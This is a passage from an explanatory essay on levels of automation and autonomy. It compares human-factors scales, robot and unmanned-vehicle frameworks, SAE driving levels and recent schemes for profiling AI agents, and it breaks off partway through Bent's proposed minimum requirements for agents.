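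The other results show that moving up the scale can lower performance before raising it again. Performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, possibly because people spent time comparing the computer's suggestions with their own. Letting the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

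Thirty people is a small group for comparing so many arrangements. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. It ranked the automated systems by *degree of automation*, which is higher when a system supports a later stage or has a higher level within a stage.

As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, though the workload pattern was weaker. Situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. These declines were most likely to appear when automation moved from supporting information analysis to supporting the choice of action.

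This boundary falls between a display that predicts a collision and one that recommends a turn, even though the operator can ignore the recommendation. The drawbacks may begin low on the ten-level ladder, around levels 2 to 4, before the computer can act at all. A rule that a human must approve every action would therefore not be enough to avoid them.

The boundary is a tendency across experiments, and there are exceptions. Endsley and Kaber found the opposite for situation awareness when the computer selected the option. In later work, they again found better awareness when automation helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or implementation. I trust the 18 experiments more on the general direction, but the exceptions suggest that the effect depends on the task and on how people use the attention they save.

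The meta-analysis isn't enough to judge whether a given system is worth having, because that also depends on how often the system fails. If automation saves a minute on each routine decision and each failure adds an hour, it saves time overall as long as it fails less than once in 61 decisions. An operator who has lost more awareness might need two hours to recover, which would lower the limit to once in 121.

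Degree of automation also doesn't fully solve the ranking problem. The repair arm has more automation at the last stage and the survey assistant has higher levels at the earlier stages, so the two parts of Onnasch and colleagues' definition rank the two systems in opposite orders.

### What a level leaves out

Johnson and colleagues object that the ten levels combine different kinds of work. Getting options is reasoning, selecting one is a decision, and starting an action is neither. Approving and reporting are ways for two parties to work together. In the condensed list, levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, levels 5 and 6 in who has authority to start the action, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the human is told afterwards.

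The levels are not evenly spaced, so averaging them means little. Suppose a robot arm needs approval to cut bolts (level 5) but turns nuts without asking and reports afterward (level 7). The average is level 6, at which the operator could veto both actions. But the operator has more control than that over cutting bolts and less over turning nuts.

Johnson and colleagues go further and doubt that the levels are in the right order. At level 3, the computer filters the options. If it omits "leave the bolt alone" and the operator has no other way to learn of that option, the computer has largely made the decision, although the human formally still chooses. An operator at level 5 who knows all four options and can refuse the computer's choice may have more control.

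They also point out that a machine at level 6 looks half autonomous on a scale of ten, but could count as fully autonomous or not autonomous at all, depending on the sense of autonomy. It is self-sufficient, because it can do every part of the task itself. But they say it has no self-directedness, because it works only at a human's request and under a human's direction. Denying it any self-directedness seems too strong to me, since at level 6 the machine can go ahead if the operator stays silent. Still, the distinction is sound, and it resembles Falcone and Castelfranchi's distinction between self-sufficiency and how much an agent may decide.

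A level also depends on the size of the task being graded. Sheridan and Verplank's original title for the table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers often dropped that limit. In the SUPERMAN example, the operator alone decides which nut to remove, so that decision is at level 1. The program decides after each pull whether to turn the nut again, without asking, so that decision is much higher on the scale, and neither grade describes the whole job. Johnson and colleagues note that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough.

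They mainly object that levels treat a job as something to divide, when the parties also depend on each other. They propose listing these dependencies for each step. With the seized nut, the operator needs the computer's reasons for suggesting a cut and its confidence in them, while the computer needs the operator's preferences and any limits on what it may damage. Other help, such as a warning that the job is running late, is useful but not essential. Two arms could both be at level 5, with one showing only "Cut? Yes/No" and the other showing the forces it measured and what else the bolt is holding up. The second arm's operator could give a much better-informed answer.

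Johnson and colleagues support this with examples and an observation about what makes teams great, not with an experiment. The two arms are enough to establish, without one, that levels omit these dependencies. Experiments would be needed to find out whether designers who list the dependencies build better systems.

David Kaber, who helped build the 1999 scale, later became a critic of levels of automation. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his lead paper in a journal's special issue noted complaints that designers should not use some levels, that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they don't address the right design question. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. They wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations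 towards the problems of real operating environments, where the models' predictions often don't match what people observe. This also seriously limits the meta-analysis, because combining many laboratory studies doesn't show what happens in a control room.

Sheridan defended the list in his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explaining that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended to guide design. He had already remarked in 2000 that people took the levels "more seriously than were expected". But others did put the levels into design guidance. The chapter *Automation* (2003) in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard includes an exhibit of them "from high to low".

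The defence works for the 1978 table, which Sheridan and Verplank limited to one decision and whose footnote allowed for other combinations. It doesn't cover the 2000 model, because Sheridan and his co-authors offered it to designers. The model's four stages address part of the complaint about mixing different kinds of work, since they separate analysing, deciding and acting. Approving and reporting are still mixed within each stage.

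Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the newer model. He argued that simplifying parts of the trade-off between the benefits of automation in routine use and the problems it causes when it fails, and elaborating others, could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. More detail could improve predictions of how operators perform, but it is less likely to settle who is responsible, because two companies could run the same arm at level 6 and one could blame the operator for a wrong cut while the other blamed the manufacturer.

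## Autonomy scales for unmanned vehicles and robots

Sheridan and Verplank graded one decision at a time, but someone buying a drone or a scout vehicle wants to know how autonomous the whole machine is. By the early 2000s, several US government agencies were specifying unmanned vehicles, and some had their own levels of autonomy. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Science Board had different sets, so "level 4" in a contract could mean two different things.

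Other ways of classifying unmanned vehicles were little help in comparing their autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, according to the defence analyst Heather Penney, the Pentagon's categories for unmanned aircraft depend on size, weight and altitude, not on autonomy. Such a system can put a drone that a pilot steers with a joystick in the same category as one that plans its own route.

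Buyers wanted a scale they could use to write specifications and compare rival machines. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page, adds that regulators might apply different rules at different levels, and that mission planners need to predict what a machine will be able to do. Huang, Messina and colleagues observed in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that robot autonomy had no commonly accepted measures, and that any such measure would have to serve many audiences. A general may want a single number, while a test engineer needs to know which tasks the robot did, on what terrain and with how much help.

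### Clough's ladder for aircraft

Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory published the Autonomous Control Levels in 2002. He distinguished autonomous systems, which can make choices free from outside influence, from automatic ones, which do exactly what their programs specify. His levels run from 0 to 10, and each has criteria for perceiving the situation, analysing it, deciding and acting. These criteria follow the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe air combat.

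| Level | Name | Some of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | A remote pilot makes the decisions |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Follows stored mission and abort plans, miles away from other aircraft |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Checks its own health and can switch to a newly uploaded plan |
| 3 | Robust response to faults and events | Judges whether it can still do the mission, and returns to base if not |
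| 4 | Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Compensates for most failures and replans its own route |
| 5 | Multi-vehicle coordination | Carries out a group's plan and avoids collisions using its own sensors |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infers what allies and enemies intend |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Needs little guidance to do its job |

A tester can check some of the lower steps by disabling a sensor in flight and seeing whether the aircraft returns home or compensates and continues the mission. It is much harder to check whether an aircraft has inferred an enemy's intentions.

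The ladder also changes what it grades at level 5, from mainly how well one aircraft copes with faults and changes of plan to how well several aircraft work together. An aircraft that crosses an ocean alone and handles every failure on the way would struggle to get past level 4. A group of small drones that hold formation but go home at the first fault would meet some criteria for level 5 and fail some for level 4. The higher number could therefore mislead a buyer who needs an aircraft to cross an ocean alone.

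### ALFUS and a bomb-disposal robot

A multi-agency working group based at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to agree on one approach for all unmanned vehicles, and produced ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) uses three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Each axis has its own metrics, such as how often the robot needs help, how many subtasks the mission has, and how rough the ground is.

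ALFUS is a way of combining test results. The evaluator breaks a mission into tasks, scores each task on the metrics, and uses weighted averages to get a score for the whole mission. The example below uses invented scores from 0 to 10 for a bomb-disposal robot, with equal weights.

| Task | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across an empty car park | 7 | 3 | 3 |
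| Look under a parked car | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cut a wire on the device | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The three averages place the robot in the lower middle of the space, although the operator does nearly everything when the robot cuts the wire. Averaging those three values gives a single score of 4.3.

If the robot does the same job at night, among rubble, the environmental scores rise to 7, 9 and 8. The operator has to help more, so human independence falls to 3, 2 and 1. The averages become 2, 5 and 8. The single number rises to 5 because the harder environment more than offsets the loss of independence, so the robot appears more autonomous even though it needs more help. Keeping the three averages separate avoids this mistake.

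Huang and his colleagues measure what they call *contextual autonomous capability*. Two of the three axes describe the job, so a score applies only to a particular robot on a particular mission in a particular place. A buyer can't assume that a score in a brochure holds for a different mission.

### Six levels of driving

According to Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (2004), the ALFUS group later became a subcommittee of SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. SAE is better known for a different scale, J3016, which it first issued in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, uses three ideas to separate its levels.

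The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does moment by moment: steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and when to travel, so even a car at the top level need not set its own goals.

The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A person takes over driving, or either the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

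The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the feature, such as motorways in daylight below a certain speed.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
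| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | User on standby | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A person has to supervise the system at Level 2 but not at Level 3. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed, but it will miss some hazards, so the driver must keep watching. At Level 3, the user can stop watching but must respond when the system signals them to take over. For example, if a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it alerts the user and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user takes over.

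At Level 4, nobody has to take over. A driverless taxi that develops a fault, for example, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A system that can usually pull over by itself, but sometimes relies on the user, is still at Level 3.

The level describes the feature in use, not the car. On one trip, a driver might leave home at Level 0, use adaptive cruise control at Level 1, add steering support at Level 2, sit through a traffic jam at Level 3, and let the car find its own parking space at Level 4. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any level, because it intervenes only for a moment.

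According to a reseller's listing, the current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September. It keeps the six levels but replaces their short labels with plainer descriptions. For instance, "conditional driving automation" is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. It also states that these descriptions are not the definitions and that the document is not a safety standard.

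### What an SAE level does not measure

SAE International stated in 2021 that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". No complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. A user who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still responsible for the fallback. The level therefore describes the intended division of work, which may differ from what people and cars actually do.

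A crash in China in October 2025 shows how large the difference can be. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a driver who let go of the wheel for about 13 seconds while using an assistance system. The car failed to detect a broken-down lorry, and the collision killed a family of three. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who neglects to supervise an assistance system still has a duty to do so.

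SAE's levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system does, since a higher level never gives the human back a task that the system does at a lower one. SAE also calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories without ranking them. This is partly right, because the levels don't rank how difficult the driving is, and Level 4 needn't be better or more advanced than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology.

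SAE recognises that operating conditions are a separate dimension, and says it combined the two "for simplicity". An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 requires both its level and its operational design domain, although people usually quote J3016 as a single ordered scale.

SAE forbids fractional levels because a "Level 2.5" would make it unclear which tasks fall to the driver and which to the system. Chinese carmakers nevertheless advertised "L2.9 smart driving", which suggests that the driver has almost nothing left to do. Under SAE's definitions, the driver of a Level 2 car must supervise continuously, however good the system is.

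The 2021 edition avoids the word "autonomous". SAE objects that people apply the word to several different levels, that it hides whether a car depends on outside communication, and that even the most advanced system doesn't govern itself, because it follows algorithms and obeys its users. The last objection resembles Luck and d'Inverno's view that a system without goals of its own isn't autonomous.

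### Sensing, planning and acting

A scale based on driving is of little use for a household robot, which may fetch a drink, remind someone to take medicine and be steered by a relative over the internet. In *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) start from a task and ask who senses, plans and acts. They arrange the answers in ten levels, six of which appear below.

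| Level | Sense | Plan | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Human | Human | Human |
| Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot |
| Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot |
| Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot |
| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |

In assisted teleoperation, a person steers the robot, but it swerves by itself if it gets too close to an obstacle. In executive control, the person gives a general goal, such as "go to the kitchen", and the robot works out the rest. In supervisory control, the robot does the whole task while a person watches and can override it.

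The framework ranks supervisory control above executive control. In its table, the robot does more of the planning under supervisory control but more of the sensing under executive control, so the ranking requires a further judgment that planning matters more.

Beer and her colleagues intended designers to choose a task first, then decide which parts of it the robot should do, and only then assign a level of autonomy. Designers would then consider how the level affects people's acceptance of the robot and their awareness of what it is doing. The level thus helps designers anticipate likely problems with a particular division of work, and the same robot may get a different level for each task.

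*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticises the frameworks of Beer and Huang for treating autonomy mainly as one dimension, the level of human involvement. This describes Beer's ten levels better than Huang's ALFUS, which has two other axes. People who hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot may dislike having less control or may feel threatened by its apparent intelligence, and a scale of human involvement can't distinguish these two reasons.

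### The revolt against levels

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that the levels focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators work together. It also held that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is.

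The board proposed examining a system in three ways instead. The first is to identify which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the mission's leader and the commanders above them. The second is to consider how the need for control changes during a mission, since a drone may need close control during an attack but very little while flying to the area. The third is to consider trade-offs, such as choosing between a plan that is efficient if all goes well and one that survives surprises. Together these describe a system more fully than a level does, but they are much harder to write into a contract as a minimum requirement.

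Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues added to this criticism in 2013 with *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The myths are that autonomy has one dimension, that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning research, that autonomy is a component one can install, that "autonomous systems" are autonomous, that full autonomy ends the need for people and machines to collaborate, that machines simply replace people, and that full autonomy is always possible and desirable.

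Their central argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Autonomy includes both self-sufficiency and self-directedness, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already separated in 2011, so one scale can't represent it.
2. No machine or person is self-sufficient in every task and situation. The bomb-disposal robot manages an empty car park but not a field of rubble.
3. Autonomy is therefore a relation between a machine, a task and a situation. Calling the machine itself "autonomous" leaves out two of the three.
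4. A research plan that aims to raise a machine's level may therefore aim at the wrong thing. Removing the operator's approval would raise the level, but showing the operator better information might do more for the mission.

The first three steps are convincing, and engineers had already accepted some of them. Huang and Messina scored robots in context. SAE grades features rather than vehicles and requires each feature's operating conditions to be stated. The argument is more damaging to Clough's scale, which gives an aircraft a single number. The fourth step is a warning about how people use levels, but it doesn't show that every scale is useless.

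The argument also leaves room for degrees within one task and situation. If one delivery robot completes 95 of 100 identical trips without help and another completes 60, the first is more self-sufficient at that job. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, rejects even these degrees, arguing that levels of autonomy are "unsound" because a system either performs a task autonomously or doesn't. This view fits a single decision with no human involved, but it works less well when a machine acts unless someone vetoes it, or when it finishes a trip but asks for help once on the way. Dividing the trip into smaller tasks would restore a yes-or-no answer for each, but the share of tasks performed autonomously would then be a matter of degree.

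### Why the numbers survive

The best argument for levels is that some decisions need a clear boundary. For example, a law has to specify whether the person behind the wheel may stop watching the road. SAE's boundary between Levels 2 and 3 can settle this, unlike a list of trade-offs, because it marks a change in what the person has to do. Clough's boundary between coping with faults and coordinating with other aircraft doesn't directly change what the operator has to do.

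Shared vocabulary is useful too. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with establishing common terms that helped engineers learn from one another, but SAE published the paper for the standard's tenth anniversary and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), who have less at stake, also find in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that specialised terms make communication more efficient, although their main evidence is a three-hour workshop with seven experts.

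Kim and colleagues question how well SAE's terms work for the general public. People still treat the levels as a ranking, although SAE cautions against it. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. Another study they cite found acceptable names for Levels 0 and 5 but no best names for Levels 2, 3 and 4, where buyers most need them.

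The alternatives to SAE's scheme also have problems. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute uses three modes, assisted, automated and autonomous, which describe the driver's role more simply, but SAE avoids the term "autonomous". Other researchers have tried to adapt Sheridan's ten levels to driving, but a later study found that these also cause confusion. Kim and colleagues conclude that SAE's scheme needs revision, but that proposing a clearly better one is "far from straightforward".

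Some governments don't use numbered levels. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge" from those that don't. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, sorts weapons mainly by whether a human operator selects the targets.

Industry guidance and government standards increasingly use the SAE levels. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published guidance in August on training people who remotely assist Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported on 1 September that China had released the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. That standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, and a separate one for Level 2 takes effect in January 2027.

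The Chinese rules set requirements by level and test safety separately. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a Level 3 or Level 4 system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Manufacturers have to test it in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads, and the authorities review the safety case. This is consistent with SAE's caution that a level alone does not indicate how safe a system is. But the rules also attach legal consequences to the levels, which SAE did not intend. According to City News Service, manufacturers will bear some of the legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4, whereas at Level 2 they had often avoided it by blaming an inattentive driver. A manufacturer's choice of level may now affect who pays after a crash.

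## Present-day profiles of AI agents and the sources they cite

Since about 2023, researchers have built scales similar to SAE's levels for cars to describe language models that can browse the web, run code and operate other software. Some of these scales rank systems by level, and others give each system a profile of its agenticness. The papers' citations help trace some of the earlier work behind these scales, but a citation proves only that an author knew of a work, and authors may have read works they don't cite.

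### Profiles before 2025

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) classifies AI systems by autonomy, goal complexity, potential to escape, and anthropomorphization. Its autonomy scale, shortened from an earlier one, has four levels. Level 0 includes a PID controller, a feedback device somewhat like a thermostat. Image classifiers and the language model GPT-2 are at level 1, and programs that pursue goals through repeated interaction with an environment are at level 2. Humans are at level 3 because they act on their own motivation.

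Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They did not define an agent. Instead they listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification* is how far the system can achieve a goal without anyone telling it how.
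- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Someone using a search engine to review the literature on a subject has to type the queries, choose the papers, follow up the references and write the review. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the subject. It scores higher on underspecification because nobody tells it which papers matter, and higher on directness because nobody approves each step.

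Chan and colleagues explain three of the characteristics through principal–agent theory, the economics of delegating work to others who have different incentives and information. The agent acts for the principal (directness), its task may take a long time (planning), and the principal doesn't tell it how to do the task (underspecification). They also cite Dennett's intentional stance, Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, and the 2021 edition of Russell and Norvig, whose definition of a rational agent, they say, captures goal-directedness and underspecification.

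Chan and colleagues use two incompatible meanings of autonomy. They quote Russell and Norvig's view that autonomy comes from an agent's own experience. But when they distinguish autonomy from agency, they use the roboticist George Bekey's 2005 definition, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". They use this definition to classify many factory robots as highly autonomous but lacking agency, because the robots affect only the products they make. A robot that repeats a fixed routine has almost no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense. Of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, directness of impact is the closest to autonomy, and none is learning. They don't cite Wooldridge and Jennings, Franklin and Graesser, Nwana, Castelfranchi, Sheridan or SAE.

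Casper and colleagues adopted the four characteristics two years later in *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agentic systems. They cite Franklin and Graesser, Russell and Norvig, and the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, but decline to choose among definitions. They count a system as agentic if it has some combination of the four characteristics "to some significant degree". This is a loose test based on characteristics that Chan and colleagues treated as matters of degree.

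Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published a different set of four dimensions in 2023: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares this set with that of Chan and colleagues and finds considerable overlap. She matches independent execution with directness of impact, and goal complexity with long-term planning. Environmental complexity has no obvious counterpart, because Chan and colleagues grade the system, not the difficulty of its surroundings.

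Bent also describes how one advocacy group extended OpenAI's idea. The group called the graded ability to achieve complex goals "agenticity" and added "agentiality", the degree to which a system has actual authority to represent its user. A shopping program that could buy anything on the internet, but had no authorisation from its user to do so, would score high on agenticity but low on agentiality.

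The third scheme of 2023, "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, grades progress towards artificial general intelligence by performance and generality, the range of tasks on which a system performs well. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent. Because it reserves "agent" for the highest level, the scale uses the word more narrowly than Russell and Norvig, whose definition includes even a clock. Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would be useful in the same way as the levels of automated driving.

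### Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contains the most detailed current profile. They wanted to help regulators match safeguards to different kinds of agent, and began by comparing seven definitions. Three are classical: Russell and Norvig's (1995), Franklin and Graesser's, and Wooldridge's (1999). The other four date from 2023 and 2024 and include one by Shavit and colleagues.

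Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that all seven definitions share autonomy, efficacy (the ability to perceive and affect an environment) and the pursuit of goals. They add generality, although they acknowledge that not every definition mentions it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, the oldest of the three classical definitions, among those that emphasise autonomous action. It supports them less than they claim, because it requires only that something can be viewed as perceiving and acting. The words they quote to show that it involves goals are about acting on the environment through effectors. The other two definitions fit much better, since Franklin and Graesser's agent pursues "its own agenda" and Wooldridge's acts autonomously to meet its design objectives.

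Each dimension has six levels. The table gives three of the scales in shortened form. The principal is usually one or more people, but can be another AI system.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal, so not an agent | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone, and the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
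| 2 | Does several tasks while the principal stands ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does every task in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
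| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy scale from SAE's levels of driving automation. Most levels correspond, but level 3 does not. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions and calls on a person to take over when it can't continue, whereas a level 3 agent asks for input only on critical decisions. The agent scale includes limited conditions only at level 4. Someone who knows what "Level 3" means for a car could therefore misunderstand what a level 3 agent does.

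Besides SAE, they cite a 2016 review of automation scales by Vagia and colleagues. They don't cite Sheridan, Parasuraman, Nwana, Castelfranchi, or Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 paper.

They illustrate goal complexity by comparing turning off a light with finding a life partner or setting a country's interest rate. A goal is more complex if it takes more steps, offers more choices along the way, or involves conflicting aims, as when a drone must search a wide area while saving power. They suggest estimating complexity from the length of the tasks an agent can complete, using the effort people need for similar tasks as a baseline. The top level combines understanding what a user means with setting one's own goals, but an agent can have one ability without the other. For example, an assistant might understand exactly what its user means by "sort out my holiday" and never set itself a goal.

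### The efficacy matrix

Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on how much that environment matters. A *simulated* environment has fixed boundaries and can often be reset. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a *physical* environment, it affects tangible objects directly.

| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
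|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the first row, each entry is the sum of an impact score (1, 2 or 3) and an environment score (0, 1 or 2). One more step of control therefore offsets one step towards a less consequential environment. Level 3 can include systems as different as a program with complete control of a simulated city, an adviser whose users make substantial changes on its recommendation, and a robot arm that can nudge a few boxes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a heuristic. They accept that the weights may need to change and suggest adding the speed, scale or reversibility of an agent's actions.

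A bigger difficulty is that many software agents fit none of the columns. A program that transfers money without asking anyone does not act through people, move tangible objects or operate in a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a financial system that executes trades worth millions of dollars to show why efficacy matters, but none of their three definitions quite fits it. Adding a column for direct action on real digital systems would solve this, but it would also require deciding how consequential digital actions are relative to physical ones, such as deleting a company's records compared with moving a box.

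### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied their scheme to four systems. These grades describe particular versions and are no guide to the language models of 2026.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

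AlphaGo pursues one goal, winning at Go, through a long sequence of moves in a simulated world. ChatGPT-3.5 handles many subjects, but its answers affect the world only through the people who read them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can also control a browser and call other programs, which raises its efficacy. The Waymo car only drives, but it drives by itself except in unusual cases, when it may request help, and its effects on traffic are direct and often irreversible.

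Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no ranking. If every combination of levels were possible, there would be 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles, and about 23% of pairs could be ranked.

AlphaGo's grade of level 3 for autonomy is debatable. It gets level 3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, but it chooses every move without help, which seems to meet the definition of level 4. The grade depends on whether the task is to play a game or to take part in a tournament, just as Sheridan and Verplank's levels depend on the size of the decision.

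An agent's profile also depends on how its model is deployed. Access to a browser can raise the same model's efficacy, and a memory can raise the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, although they leave open how much an agent can change before it counts as a different one.

### Grading the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade only autonomy, which they define as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capabilities. To illustrate this, the paper uses one agent whose model, tools, computer and request stay the same throughout. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United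 States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research and asks for preferences, and the user can pause it but may have no way to take control |
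| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only for approval in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only monitor the agent |

The names are easy to confuse with those in "Levels of AGI", because "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 there and to the human at level 3 here. An "approver" approves only a few actions, since an agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy in this scheme.

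Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they take to be the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without anyone checking its calculations. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Access to tools therefore counts towards agency, and freedom from supervision counts towards autonomy. IBM had put both on one axis in the 1990s.

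In their scheme, a user can also be an AI system. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot becomes that agent's user. The specialist may ask the chatbot for more details without becoming a user, because it didn't make the original request.

They cite Russell and Norvig for the meaning of "agent". For autonomy, they start from a sentence in Bekey about operating without a human, which Chan and colleagues also use, and widen it to allow anything from direct user control to light supervision.

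*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) presents a method for classifying the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. As background, it traces graded autonomy from Sheridan and Verplank through Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model to SAE and "Levels of AGI", but it grades agents on the newest scale, Feng and colleagues' five levels.

Mitchell and colleagues use another scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). A system moves up it as its user supplies less input and its developers write less of the code that determines what it does. One can happen without the other. A nightly backup program, for example, needs no input, but its developers wrote every line. As an alternative to levels, they refer readers to Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which they call a classic categorisation "with consensus".

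### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent thought the word "agent" had become too vague for researchers to compare results. She proposes a threshold followed by a profile, so some systems receive no grade at all. To be an agent, a system must have three things:

1. *Environmental impact.* Its actions must make lasting changes that others can observe or measure.
2. *Goal-directed behaviour.* It must pursue goals through planning in several steps and adapt them to its environment.
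3. *State awareness.* It must keep and update some representation of its environment between interactions.

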